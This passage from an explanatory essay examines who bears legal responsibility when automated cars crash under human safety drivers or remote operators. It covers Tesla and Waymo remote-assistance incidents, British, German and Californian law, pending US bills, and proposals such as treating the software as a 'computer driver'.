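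The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate and announced that he would introduce a bill to set standards for signal delays, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff.

### Who had authority over the car?

The five parts of authority show how much these jobs differ:

| | Tesla's in-car monitor | Tesla's remote operator | Waymo's remote assistant |
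|---|---|---|---|
| Physical power | Can call for help, but has no pedals at her seat | Can drive at up to 10 mph | Can advise, but not steer or brake |
| Time | Has only as long as the hazard allows | Can look before moving a stationary car | Has seconds, and the car may act first |
| Information | Sees the road directly | Relies on video, audio and vehicle data | Sees the car's request and a remote view of the scene |
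| Training | Not covered in Tesla's reply to Markey | Classroom, driving and simulated cases | A certificate for each type of task, renewed every six months |
| Say over design and staffing | Tesla chooses her seat | Tesla sets her shifts and tools | Waymo sets her shifts and tools, though she can log off when tired |

A Tesla remote operator who is driving has the most control of the three. She also has one advantage over Vasquez, because she takes over a stationary car and can refuse to move it until she understands what is around it. If she hits something in plain view, she is in much the same position as any careless driver, unless the video was poor or the signal was slow.

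Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote operator took control, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* says the monitor reported minor injuries. In January 2026, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour after a monitor asked for help with navigation. In May, an operator was guiding a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour.

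Tesla described the stump as hidden, which may excuse the Houston operator, but a fence and a barricade are easier to see. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told Wired that the Austin crashes raise questions about how much the operators could see and how long the signal took to reach them. Tesla controls both the operators' view and the signal delay, but has not published information about either.

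Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after a crash. No one can tell whether Tesla's operators are bad at driving cars remotely without knowing how often they do it successfully.

#### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant who only gives advice can also cause a dangerous error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

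The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice, and his office reasonably cites this incident as a reason to doubt that. The agent could not steer or brake, but she had more influence than the word "advice" suggests, since the car had stopped correctly and then moved off after her answer.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. She was working in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain it either, since the bus was standing still. What she could see matters more. She was probably careless if the picture clearly showed the lights and stop arms. Otherwise, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed a system in which one wrong word could send the car past a school bus.

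Waymo had good reason to be cautious about school buses. The Austin school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Waymo could have required a second agent to confirm the answer before a car passed a bus.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to work. If it followed that policy here, the agent was decertified long before investigators could say whether the design was at fault. Aurora told Markey that it investigates how an error happened and may then change its tools or procedures. That approach is more likely to uncover a problem that would also mislead the next person.

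#### The operator on the form

Electrek's account of the three Tesla crashes mentions no penalty for the operators or the company. The damage was slight, and Tesla would normally be vicariously liable for any damage its operators negligently caused.

Until recently, it was hard to tell who had been driving. NHTSA's crash form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and Tesla first reported a remote operator there for the Houston crash. In all its other reports, it either left the field blank or listed someone inside the vehicle. It also withheld its written accounts of the crashes until May 2026. Before then, the public record of the two Austin crashes listed either no operator or one in the car, although the person driving was remote.

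## Which laws move liability from the person to the company?

The laws that shield a human overseer from blame mostly cover cars that a government has approved to drive themselves, or cars with nobody in the driver's seat. They generally don't protect safety drivers, who sit in the driver's seat of cars without that approval. Britain, Germany and the American states differ on who must compensate a dead pedestrian's family, but prosecutors in all of them can charge a safety driver who was careless.

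### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has the most detailed of these laws, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It protects the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to operate the controls of an authorised vehicle but is not driving while an authorised self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". If the car runs a red light or kills a pedestrian, prosecutors cannot charge her with careless or dangerous driving. She must still be sober and hold a licence, because the immunity does not cover her condition or qualifications.

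She can remain immune even after she takes control. Suppose the car steers towards a cyclist and she grabs the wheel half a second before the impact. If the collision results from what the car did, she stays immune unless her driving in that half second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". The rule gives her some protection against the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish described in aviation.

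The user-in-charge loses her immunity in four situations:

- The car has issued a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", and the time allowed for responding has run out.
- She chooses to leave the car where it is illegally parked or stopped.
- The car uses a road without paying the toll or charge.
- The feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because she tampered with the car, or because she knows that someone else did.

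The first exception matters most. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, a valid request must be perceptible to anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge and give that person enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, signal again when the time is up, and deal safely with a person who never responds. If it doesn't deal safely with a user-in-charge who misses the request, and that failure results in the offence, she keeps her immunity. A user-in-charge who falls asleep in an approved car may therefore have a defence that Ruth, the imaginary safety driver who fell asleep in her prototype, would not have.

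The Act also requires the defendant to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended. If she argues instead that the car failed to deal properly with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of her evidence would be in the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* lists access to such data among the issues the government has yet to resolve, though it discusses this in relation to insurers.

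The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for the driving to a company. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it, and the Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight.

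If a company's car drives badly, regulators can order the company to put things right, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. The Act keeps criminal penalties mainly for companies that give false safety information or withhold it, and makes them heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise was prosecuted in the United States for a similar offence.

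The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate the victim when an approved vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to wait while an insurer and a software company argue about a defect. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* presents the 2024 Act as building on this arrangement.

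Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the remaining provisions, including the immunity, to take effect from late 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government introduced permits for driverless passenger services on 15 May 2026 and opened applications for a pilot scheme a week later. The government had not yet responded to its call for evidence on how to authorise vehicles and investigate incidents.

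One change will come sooner, on 7 January 2027, when companies will be barred from using words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has approved it as able to drive itself. This matters for owners like McGee, whose case depended partly on what a product name had led him to expect. "Autopilot" is not one of the restricted words, so a complaint about that name would have to rely on a separate offence of misleading users about what a vehicle can do.

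### The British safety driver

None of this protection applies to a person who supervises a prototype. She cannot be a user-in-charge, because her car is not an authorised vehicle. The 2018 Act also does not help a pedestrian her car hits, since it covers only vehicles on the government's list, and only while they are driving in a mode that nobody needs to monitor.

Under the Department for Transport's November 2023 *Code of Practice* for trials, the safety driver is responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle at all times, whether or not the software is driving. She must be ready to take over "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". The lack of a takeover request helps to keep a user-in-charge immune, but it does not change a safety driver's duty. The usual laws on driver behaviour also apply to her, including the ban on watching a screen for anything unrelated to the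 journey.

Under the code, the safety driver shares responsibility with the trial's organisers. Responsibility for running a trial safely "always rests with those organising the trial", who should consider putting a second driver in the car and should have a way to detect distraction. A court may count a company's failure to follow the code against it, but following the code does not guarantee immunity. These provisions are mostly recommendations, so a company that copied Uber's use of a lone operator would not have broken the law merely by doing so.

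The Department for Transport revised its code of practice on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). But a code of practice cannot create immunity from prosecution. Parliament would have to do that, and it has done so only for people in authorised vehicles.

### Germany's keeper

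German law relies much less on fault. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle (the *Halter*, usually its owner) must pay if the operation of the vehicle kills or injures someone. The keeper can avoid liability only by showing force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, which does not include a software error. An early form of this rule dates from 1909, long before automated cars, but it suits them well. The company that runs a test fleet is normally the keeper of every car in it.

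The Act caps this strict liability at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. The cap rises to €10 million if the harm comes from the use of an automated or autonomous function that the Act covers. A family with larger losses has to prove negligence to recover the rest. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award.

The driver is also liable unless she proves that she was not at fault. Under a 2017 amendment, a person who switches on a highly or fully automated function remains the driver while it steers. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must take over without delay if the system asks her to, or if she should realize from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

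In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver and created the role of technical supervisor. The supervisor is a named person who may work remotely and can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. She must assess these proposals, deactivate the vehicle when it signals that she should, respond to its status reports, and contact the passengers if it has stopped in a safe state. Most of these duties begin with a signal, so the law does not require her to watch an uneventful road for hours.

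The keeper must make sure that somebody performs these tasks and must insure the supervisor. Because the supervisor is not a driver, the law does not presume that she was at fault, so a victim who sues her must prove that she was. Waymo's remote agents do similar work, but no statute defines their duties or to whom they owe them.

In Germany, prototypes need a separate permit from the federal motor authority, and someone must monitor them constantly. The driver monitors an automated function, and an on-site technical supervisor monitors an autonomous one. German law therefore recognises the safety driver's role but gives her no immunity, and either the driver or the supervisor can be charged with negligent homicide.

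Strict liability does not cover people who are injured while helping to operate the vehicle, including the safety driver. A pedestrian hit by the test car can claim from the keeper without proving fault, but an employed safety driver who gets whiplash when the car brakes for no reason cannot, and has to rely on workplace accident insurance.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives German victims another way to claim compensation from the company. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology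 is complex.

A prototype tested on a public road has probably been "put into service", because the term includes a company's first commercial use of a product that it has not sold. The maker might argue that nobody is entitled to expect a finished product during a test, although pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the test.

### Arizona and California

In the United States, mainly state law determines whether liability moves from the person to the company, and in both states the answer depends a good deal on whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

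On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, Governor Ducey signed an executive order that let police cite the company testing or operating a car with no human aboard if the car broke traffic laws. This rule did not help Vasquez, who was sitting behind the wheel. Arizona's traffic code defines a driver as a person who drives or is in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, and that phrase probably covers someone who can take the wheel at any moment. Arizona's legislature put rules for driverless cars into statute in 2021.

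California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who causes the technology to engage. A test driver is therefore the operator throughout her shift, regardless of who wrote the software or sent her out.

The second half of that definition was never much use to police. In *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, Jacobs recounts that officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice prompts a review by the DMV, which can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company does not fix the problem. National Law Review adds that companies must also be able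 to clear their vehicles from an area within two minutes of a police request.

A DMV permit restriction can cost a company far more than a traffic fine. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the company had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because they might enter closed construction zones. The DMV did not need to identify a careless person or wait for someone to get hurt. If each car had carried a test driver, police could also have ticketed the three drivers.

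Other states are still deciding whom to hold responsible. A bill before Ohio's legislature would make the owner of a driverless vehicle responsible for its traffic violations, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. The company would be responsible as long as companies own the fleets, but if private buyers ever own such cars, they would be responsible for software they cannot inspect. Mike Maillis, a lawyer who supports the bill, objects that injured people might still have to prove a design flaw. He wants strict liability for owners or manufacturers, which would bring Ohio closer to German law.

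### Congress, and what became of the Tempe recommendations

Congress has not passed a liability law for automated cars. Its leading bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would not add liability rules or protect compliant manufacturers from lawsuits, according to National Law Review. The bill would require manufacturers to keep a "safety case", a documented argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles are safe. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) lists the topics a safety case would have to cover, including school buses, emergency vehicles, local traffic laws and cybersecurity. The list does not include the supervision of safety drivers.

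The bill could still affect liability indirectly. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles. National Law Review describes a narrower effect, in which the bill would override state manufacturing bans that conflict with it. California's notices would be much less likely to be overridden under the narrower reading.

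A subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. It was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to a large highway bill, but the full House never voted on the highway bill, as Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reports. Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

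The highway bill would count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time under the federal limits on truckers' hours, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. An employer could not then treat supervision as rest. The provision would not change who is liable, but it would give an exhausted overseer a federal rule to cite. It would not cover someone in a passenger car, as Vasquez was.

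Federal regulators could have acted without Congress. After Tempe, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests on public roads, and to judge whether each plan included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring operators' attention. NHTSA has left these self-assessments voluntary. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, which has made incidents like Tesla's remote-driving collisions visible to outsiders. But companies file these reports only after a crash, whereas the NTSB wanted NHTSA to check beforehand whether they were monitoring their drivers.

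In July 2026, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules would govern the software rather than the working conditions of the person supervising it. In November, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* still found no clear nationwide rules.

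The NTSB asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. The state's 2021 statute adopted neither measure. It requires paperwork mainly from companies that want to run cars without a driver, but the Tempe car had a driver. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge the same measures on other states. The association published revised testing guidelines in 2020 but cannot compel anyone to follow them. The sixth recommendation went to Uber, which sold its self-driving division to Aurora soon afterwards.

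The NTSB made no recommendation to California, whose permit system and rules on test drivers come much closer to what the agency wanted. A company can still choose to test in a state that requires less.

### One crash in three places

A prototype is travelling at 40 miles an hour, and its one safety driver is rested and watching the road. A pedestrian walks out three seconds before the car would reach him. The software does not brake or sound an alert. The safety driver sees him but needs a moment to realise that the car will not stop. She brakes 2.14 seconds after he appeared, which is the average Zhang and colleagues found for Level 2 supervisors. With firm braking, the car hits him at about 23 miles an hour, and he dies. A person driving the car manually who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped about four metres short of him.

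| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in law | The safety driver | The safety driver, or no driver if she counts as a technical supervisor | The safety driver, as "operator" |
| Who pays if she was careless | The company, as her employer | The company, as keeper and employer | The company, as her employer |
| Who pays if she was not | The company, if the family proves its negligence | The company, as keeper, up to the cap | The company, if the family proves its negligence |
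| Main charge she could face | Causing death by careless driving, up to five years | Negligent homicide, up to five years | Vehicular manslaughter, up to one year for ordinary negligence |
| What the state can do to the company | Prosecute it for corporate manslaughter or a health and safety offence | Fine it up to €5 million for a manager's negligent crime | Suspend its permit or prosecute it for manslaughter |

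The German family has the simplest claim because the company pays for a death its car caused, whether or not 2.14 seconds was too slow.

Fault-based law can make the company pay and still leave the safety driver with the blame. In Britain and California, the family's easiest route to compensation may be to show that her delay was careless, because her employer would then owe the money and the family would not need to make a difficult argument about the software. English courts have held even a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so the claim might well succeed. The family's lawyers therefore have a reason to show that an attentive employee drove badly, even though the company's software and missing alert did more to cause the death.

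Product liability law may not shift liability to the company when the car is a prototype that its maker has kept for itself. Under British law, a maker has a defence if it never supplied the product to anyone, and California's strict liability applies to products that a company has put on the market. Such a prototype is hard to bring under either rule. The EU directive avoids this problem if a test drive counts as putting the car into service.

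The criminal charges depend on whom a court compares her with. A British jury would ask what a competent and careful driver would have done, given the circumstances she could be expected to know about. A prosecutor could point to the ordinary motorist who stops four metres short. Her lawyers would reply that the circumstances included a car that usually brakes for itself, and that she responded as quickly as the average supervisor. German criminal courts also ask whether the individual defendant was capable of the care they demand, so evidence about human monitoring would be relevant to her defence.

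California requires only ordinary negligence for the lesser form of vehicular manslaughter, a lower standard than Vasquez's prosecutors had to meet in Arizona. On these facts, an attentive safety driver whose response was normal for the task should avoid conviction in all three places. But no statute in any of them stops a prosecutor from bringing the case, the way British law will for the user of an approved car.

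A company's liability varies more between jurisdictions than the safety driver's. A company can be convicted of involuntary manslaughter in California, where the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts in 2020 over a wildfire. German law does not recognise corporate crime, but authorities can fine a company for offences by its managers. The most promising charge against a test programme is in Britain, where health and safety law requires employers to protect the public from their work as far as reasonably practicable. The employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and prosecutors need not show that its failure caused the death. Proving causation would have been one of the hardest parts of a case against Uber.

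### Approval as the dividing line

Under these laws, whether a person can be prosecuted for bad driving depends on whether the vehicle is approved or the driver's seat is empty. Compensation follows other rules. In Germany, for example, the vehicle's keeper must pay whether it is a prototype or an ordinary family car.

Lawmakers have a sound reason not to give test drivers immunity. When a government authorises a self-driving car, it takes responsibility for checking that nobody needs to watch the road. Nobody has made that check for a prototype, so someone must watch the road, and an employee who could never be penalised for looking away would have less reason to do so. Vasquez's streaming records show that this concern is real.

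That reason applies much better to deliberate distraction than to a late reaction by someone who was paying attention. Under the British Act, if a person takes control in the last half second before a crash that the car set in motion, only what she does after taking over can count against her. This rule does not apply to a safety driver, although she can be in the same position with less reliable software and no authorised company behind it.

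The line also lets a company influence who is liable for a car by choosing how to license it. Uber and the British firm Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, four months after permits for driverless services became available. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars instead have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. There is no sign that the companies chose this route to avoid liability, and Waymo's London service has slipped to 2027 because it lacks a driverless permit. But software is already driving paying passengers, and if one of the cars runs a red light, the police can still send the summons to the person behind the wheel.

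## What would make it fair to hold a safety driver responsible?

It is fair to blame a safety driver for doing her job badly if a trained person could have done it well. The five parts of authority help an investigator judge that after one crash. A regulator who wants to know in advance needs conditions that a company can plainly meet or miss. These six cover most of what went wrong at Uber:

- The company has tested its own operators, on shifts as long as the real ones, and knows how often they miss a software error.
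- Speeds and routes leave an attentive operator enough time to notice an error and correct it.
- Every operator has passed an examination that includes unexpected failures.
- Shifts have a fixed limit, with regular breaks from supervising.
- A person or an alarm responds within seconds when an operator looks away for too long.
- An operator can end a run because she is tired or distrusts the software, without losing pay or risking her job.

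Giving the operator enough time to react is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee, because a company can't warn an operator about an error its software has not noticed. It can instead lower the car's speed so that the operator needs less distance to stop. With firm braking and the average reaction time for Level 2 supervisors, an operator needs 61 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour and 33 metres from 25.

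A safety driver can sometimes be responsible even when one of the conditions for fairness is not met. For example, a long shift does not excuse a driver who starts watching a film in the first ten minutes of it.

### What the existing standards require

The most detailed guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE. AVSC (2019) issued it eleven days before the NTSB adopted its report on Tempe. AVSC says operators should pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise a car on public roads. They should also practise on staged failures, which trainers must never set up in traffic. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline and rules out personal phones, headphones and eating. It also recommends monitoring operators with live alerts or, failing that, regular reviews of the recordings.

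AVSC recommends a crew of at least two only for early-stage testing, but warns in the same guidance that an operator's attention is more likely to wander as the software matures and fails less often. A company that follows the guidance could therefore remove the second person just as the first finds it harder to concentrate, and would have to rely on the monitoring system to make up for that.

SAE International (2020) incorporated AVSC's guidance into J3018, its standard for road tests, and upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. J3018 covers test drivers' training, workload and monitoring, as well as the choice of routes. In July 2026 SAE added a way for drivers to prove their skill to an examiner (SAE International, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, 2026). A certificate is useful evidence that a driver can do the job, but her employer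 could still assign her a twelve-hour shift.

Neither the AVSC guidance, which AVSC calls "entirely voluntary", nor J3018 is binding by itself. Companies can ask outsiders to check their compliance. In 2021, according to AVSC, the developer Argo AI had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit how it selected, trained and oversaw test drivers. A jury can also treat a company's departure from the industry's own guidance as evidence of carelessness.

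California's rules bind anyone who tests autonomous vehicles there. The California DMV's final text requires a test driver to have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must certify that the driver is competent and has completed its training, which must include behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver.

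| Condition | AVSC guidance (voluntary) | California's test-driver rules (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| A task people can perform | Clear division of duties; a crew of two in early testing | Driver must know the system's limits and be able to drive safely in all test conditions |
| Enough time to act | Briefings on known limitations; no minimum time | No minimum time |
| Tested training | Written and practical tests, repeated periodically | Training and certification by the company; no set examination |
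| Limits on shifts | Written limit on hours; regular breaks | Hours limits for heavy vehicles only |
| Live attention monitoring | Live alerts or periodic review | Not required |
| Right to stop | Breaks as needed; operators encouraged to raise concerns | Not specified |

California regulates who can be a test driver more strictly than how companies manage those drivers. It requires a company that uses remote drivers to describe how it will reduce their fatigue, but does not require this for the test driver of an ordinary car. Regulators could ask about fatigue and monitoring when they review a company's safety case, which California now requires even for tests with a driver aboard.

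California's rules for test drivers also bind the manufacturer, so if a test driver is watching a film, the company is arguably breaking the rules too, and the DMV can act against its permit.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want courts to examine the software's driving as they would a person's. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a statute that treats the software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction that can be negligent. The computer driver would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. According to *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), the manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

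If a car ran a red light and killed someone, the family would only have to show that a careful person would have stopped, not find the fault in the car's code. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that product liability should be a last resort in such cases, and asked it to make J3018 compulsory.

The proposal would help an attentive safety driver whose reaction was normal for a supervisor but too slow to save a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could argue that an ordinary motorist would have stopped in time and that the software did not brake at all, instead of trying to prove that the safety driver was careless. The company would then pay without anyone having to blame the driver.

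*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends existing law, arguing that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools. But it accepts that fault can be hard to assign when nobody can identify a single design flaw or programming mistake. It mentions a motorcyclist who sued General Motors after a self-driving test vehicle hit him. The two sides disputed the roles of the safety driver and the software. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, that dispute would have mattered less to him, because the company would have been liable whether the driver or the software was at fault.

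Another objection is that heavy liability could keep useful technology off the road. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) suggests that governments could cap damages to reassure manufacturers, which would leave some victims to bear part of their losses. It also reports Koopman's reply that clear rules could increase sales by reassuring buyers. For a test fleet, the extra cost should be modest, since the employer already pays when its safety driver is careless. The new rule would mainly add cases where the driver was careful but the software drove badly.

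The software might also be safer than people overall and still occasionally make a mistake that no attentive person would. The company would have to pay for that mistake despite the crashes its software had avoided. This seems acceptable, because a good record doesn't excuse a human driver from paying when she runs a red light.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) argue that treating the software as a driver would keep questions of liability with the states. Prosecutors would still have to decide whether to charge the safety driver, the managers or the company.

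### Protecting the operator

Widen and Koopman's statute would also set a period during the handover from software to human when the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law. This period could last ten seconds from the takeover request, a figure from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman ask whether ten seconds would always be enough, since a car might hand over control in a situation from which no reasonable driver could recover in time.

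A fixed period makes the law predictable, but it will sometimes be too short and sometimes too long. Drivers took almost 20 seconds on average to take over in one of the experimental conditions that Zhang and colleagues pooled. But a driver who can see a child in the road should not be able to wait ten seconds and escape blame.

The larger problem for safety drivers is that the period starts with a request to take over, and a prototype may not issue one before its most dangerous errors. When a request comes very late, the rule could also excuse too much. Uber's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so a ten-second period would have covered the impact, although Vasquez had been looking down repeatedly for minutes. The rule should excuse only what a driver does during the handover, not an earlier failure to watch the road. Koopman pairs the rule with a duty to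 intervene whenever a person could reasonably be expected to know she should.

#### Employer indemnity

An employer can indemnify its operators by promising to pay any damages and legal costs they incur through their work. Vicarious liability lets a victim collect from the company, but the company can sometimes recover the money from its employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father at work. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their duties, but a contractor would need to negotiate that protection.

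An operator with a full indemnity has less financial reason to be careful. The company could exclude deliberate misconduct, but then it would have a financial interest in finding that the operator had committed it. Under such a policy, Uber would have saved money after the Tempe crash by concluding that Vasquez was watching television rather than reading company messages. It would be fairer for the company to pay for the operator's defence until a court decided whether there was deliberate misconduct.

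#### Crimes of deliberate disregard

Legislatures could limit criminal liability to operators who deliberately disregard a safety rule. An operator whose attention drifted would then not face charges, but one who chose to stream a show might. Widen and Koopman complain in JURIST that Vasquez's prosecutors ignored automation complacency as an excuse. European aviation law makes a related distinction through "just culture", which protects staff who make honest mistakes consistent with their training, but not those who commit gross negligence or wilful violations.

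A weakness of this proposal is that the company writes most of the rules an operator could break. If it banned any glance away from the road, nearly every operator would sometimes knowingly break the ban, and the company could point to the violation after a crash. Courts should therefore count only violations of rules that people can follow and that the company enforces.

The narrower law would also protect a paid professional from charges of gross negligence that an ordinary motorist could still face, which is hard to justify to a victim's family. The aviation approach is better on this point. Gross negligence could remain a crime, provided the court compares the defendant with another trained person supervising a similar car.

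### Who can prevent the crash most cheaply?

Economists of law ask which rule would reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider. If held liable, that party will take a precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The cheapest cost avoider is not always the last person who could have stopped the accident.

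Suppose a company runs 50 test cars with one operator in each. Operators' inattention leads to one fatal crash every five years, and each costs $12 million, counting the value of the life lost. The expected loss is $2.4 million a year. All the figures here are invented:

| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction in fatal crashes | Loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fine on the operator after a fatal crash | Almost nothing | 5 percent | $120,000 |
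| Attention cameras, with staff to respond to alerts | $200,000 | 50 percent | $1.2 million |
| A second operator in every car | $3 million | 70 percent | $1.68 million |

The fine has little effect because each operator has only a 1-in-250 chance of being in a fatal crash in a given year. Her expected penalty is $400 a year, less than $2 per working day, and she might be unable to pay the full fine. The cameras save $1 million more than they cost. Only the company can install them, and it has a financial reason to do so if it must pay for the crashes, but not if the law places the whole loss on the operator.

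The second operator costs more than she saves in this example, but that could change with less mature software. If the fleet would otherwise have one fatal crash a year, cameras would reduce the expected loss from $12 million to $6 million. A second operator who prevented 70 percent of the remaining crashes would then save another $4.2 million and cost $3 million in wages. Judging Uber's decision to remove the second operator therefore requires an estimate of how often the software and a lone operator would fail together.

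Calabresi's test can favour suing the operator rather than the company. An operator can put her phone away at no expense, so she is the cheapest cost avoider for that precaution. But it also matters who will respond to the threat of liability. After months without an incident, she may underestimate a small risk, whereas the company can see the whole fleet's record.

In theory, holding operators liable could lead to the same precautions as holding the company liable, because operators would demand higher wages for riskier work and the company would buy cameras to keep its wage bill down. But this works only if operators know the risk and can refuse the job. A new recruit probably can't estimate how often an unfamiliar prototype will fail to detect a pedestrian.

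### Why keep some liability for the operator?

A phone ban needs some penalty for violations, and Uber's operators could break theirs many times before anyone noticed. A small penalty that comes quickly may work better than a severe one after a rare crash. Suppose the invented company withholds a $200 bonus each time a camera catches an operator using her phone, and the cameras catch half of all violations. An operator who picks up her phone ten times a month would expect to lose $1,000 a month, compared with $400 a year from the threatened fine.

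This argument supports discipline at work more than prison. California has a sanction between the two. Each test driver needs a permit, and a company must immediately remove any driver who no longer meets the state's requirements. But bonuses and permits are suited to ordinary violations, not to a death. If a rested operator knowingly stops watching the road and kills someone, losing her job may seem a trivial response.

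The victim's family may also want an individual to answer for what happened, because a company can pay a settlement that covers a funeral and lost income without anyone admitting a mistake. This is a reason to hold the operator accountable for her own choices, and equally to identify the managers who removed a safeguard. It does not justify convicting someone just for being closest to the crash, because the family does not benefit from a false account of why their relative died.

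### The European rule on human overseers

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight that resembles several of the six conditions. Article 26(2) requires anyone who deploys a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A deploying organisation that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

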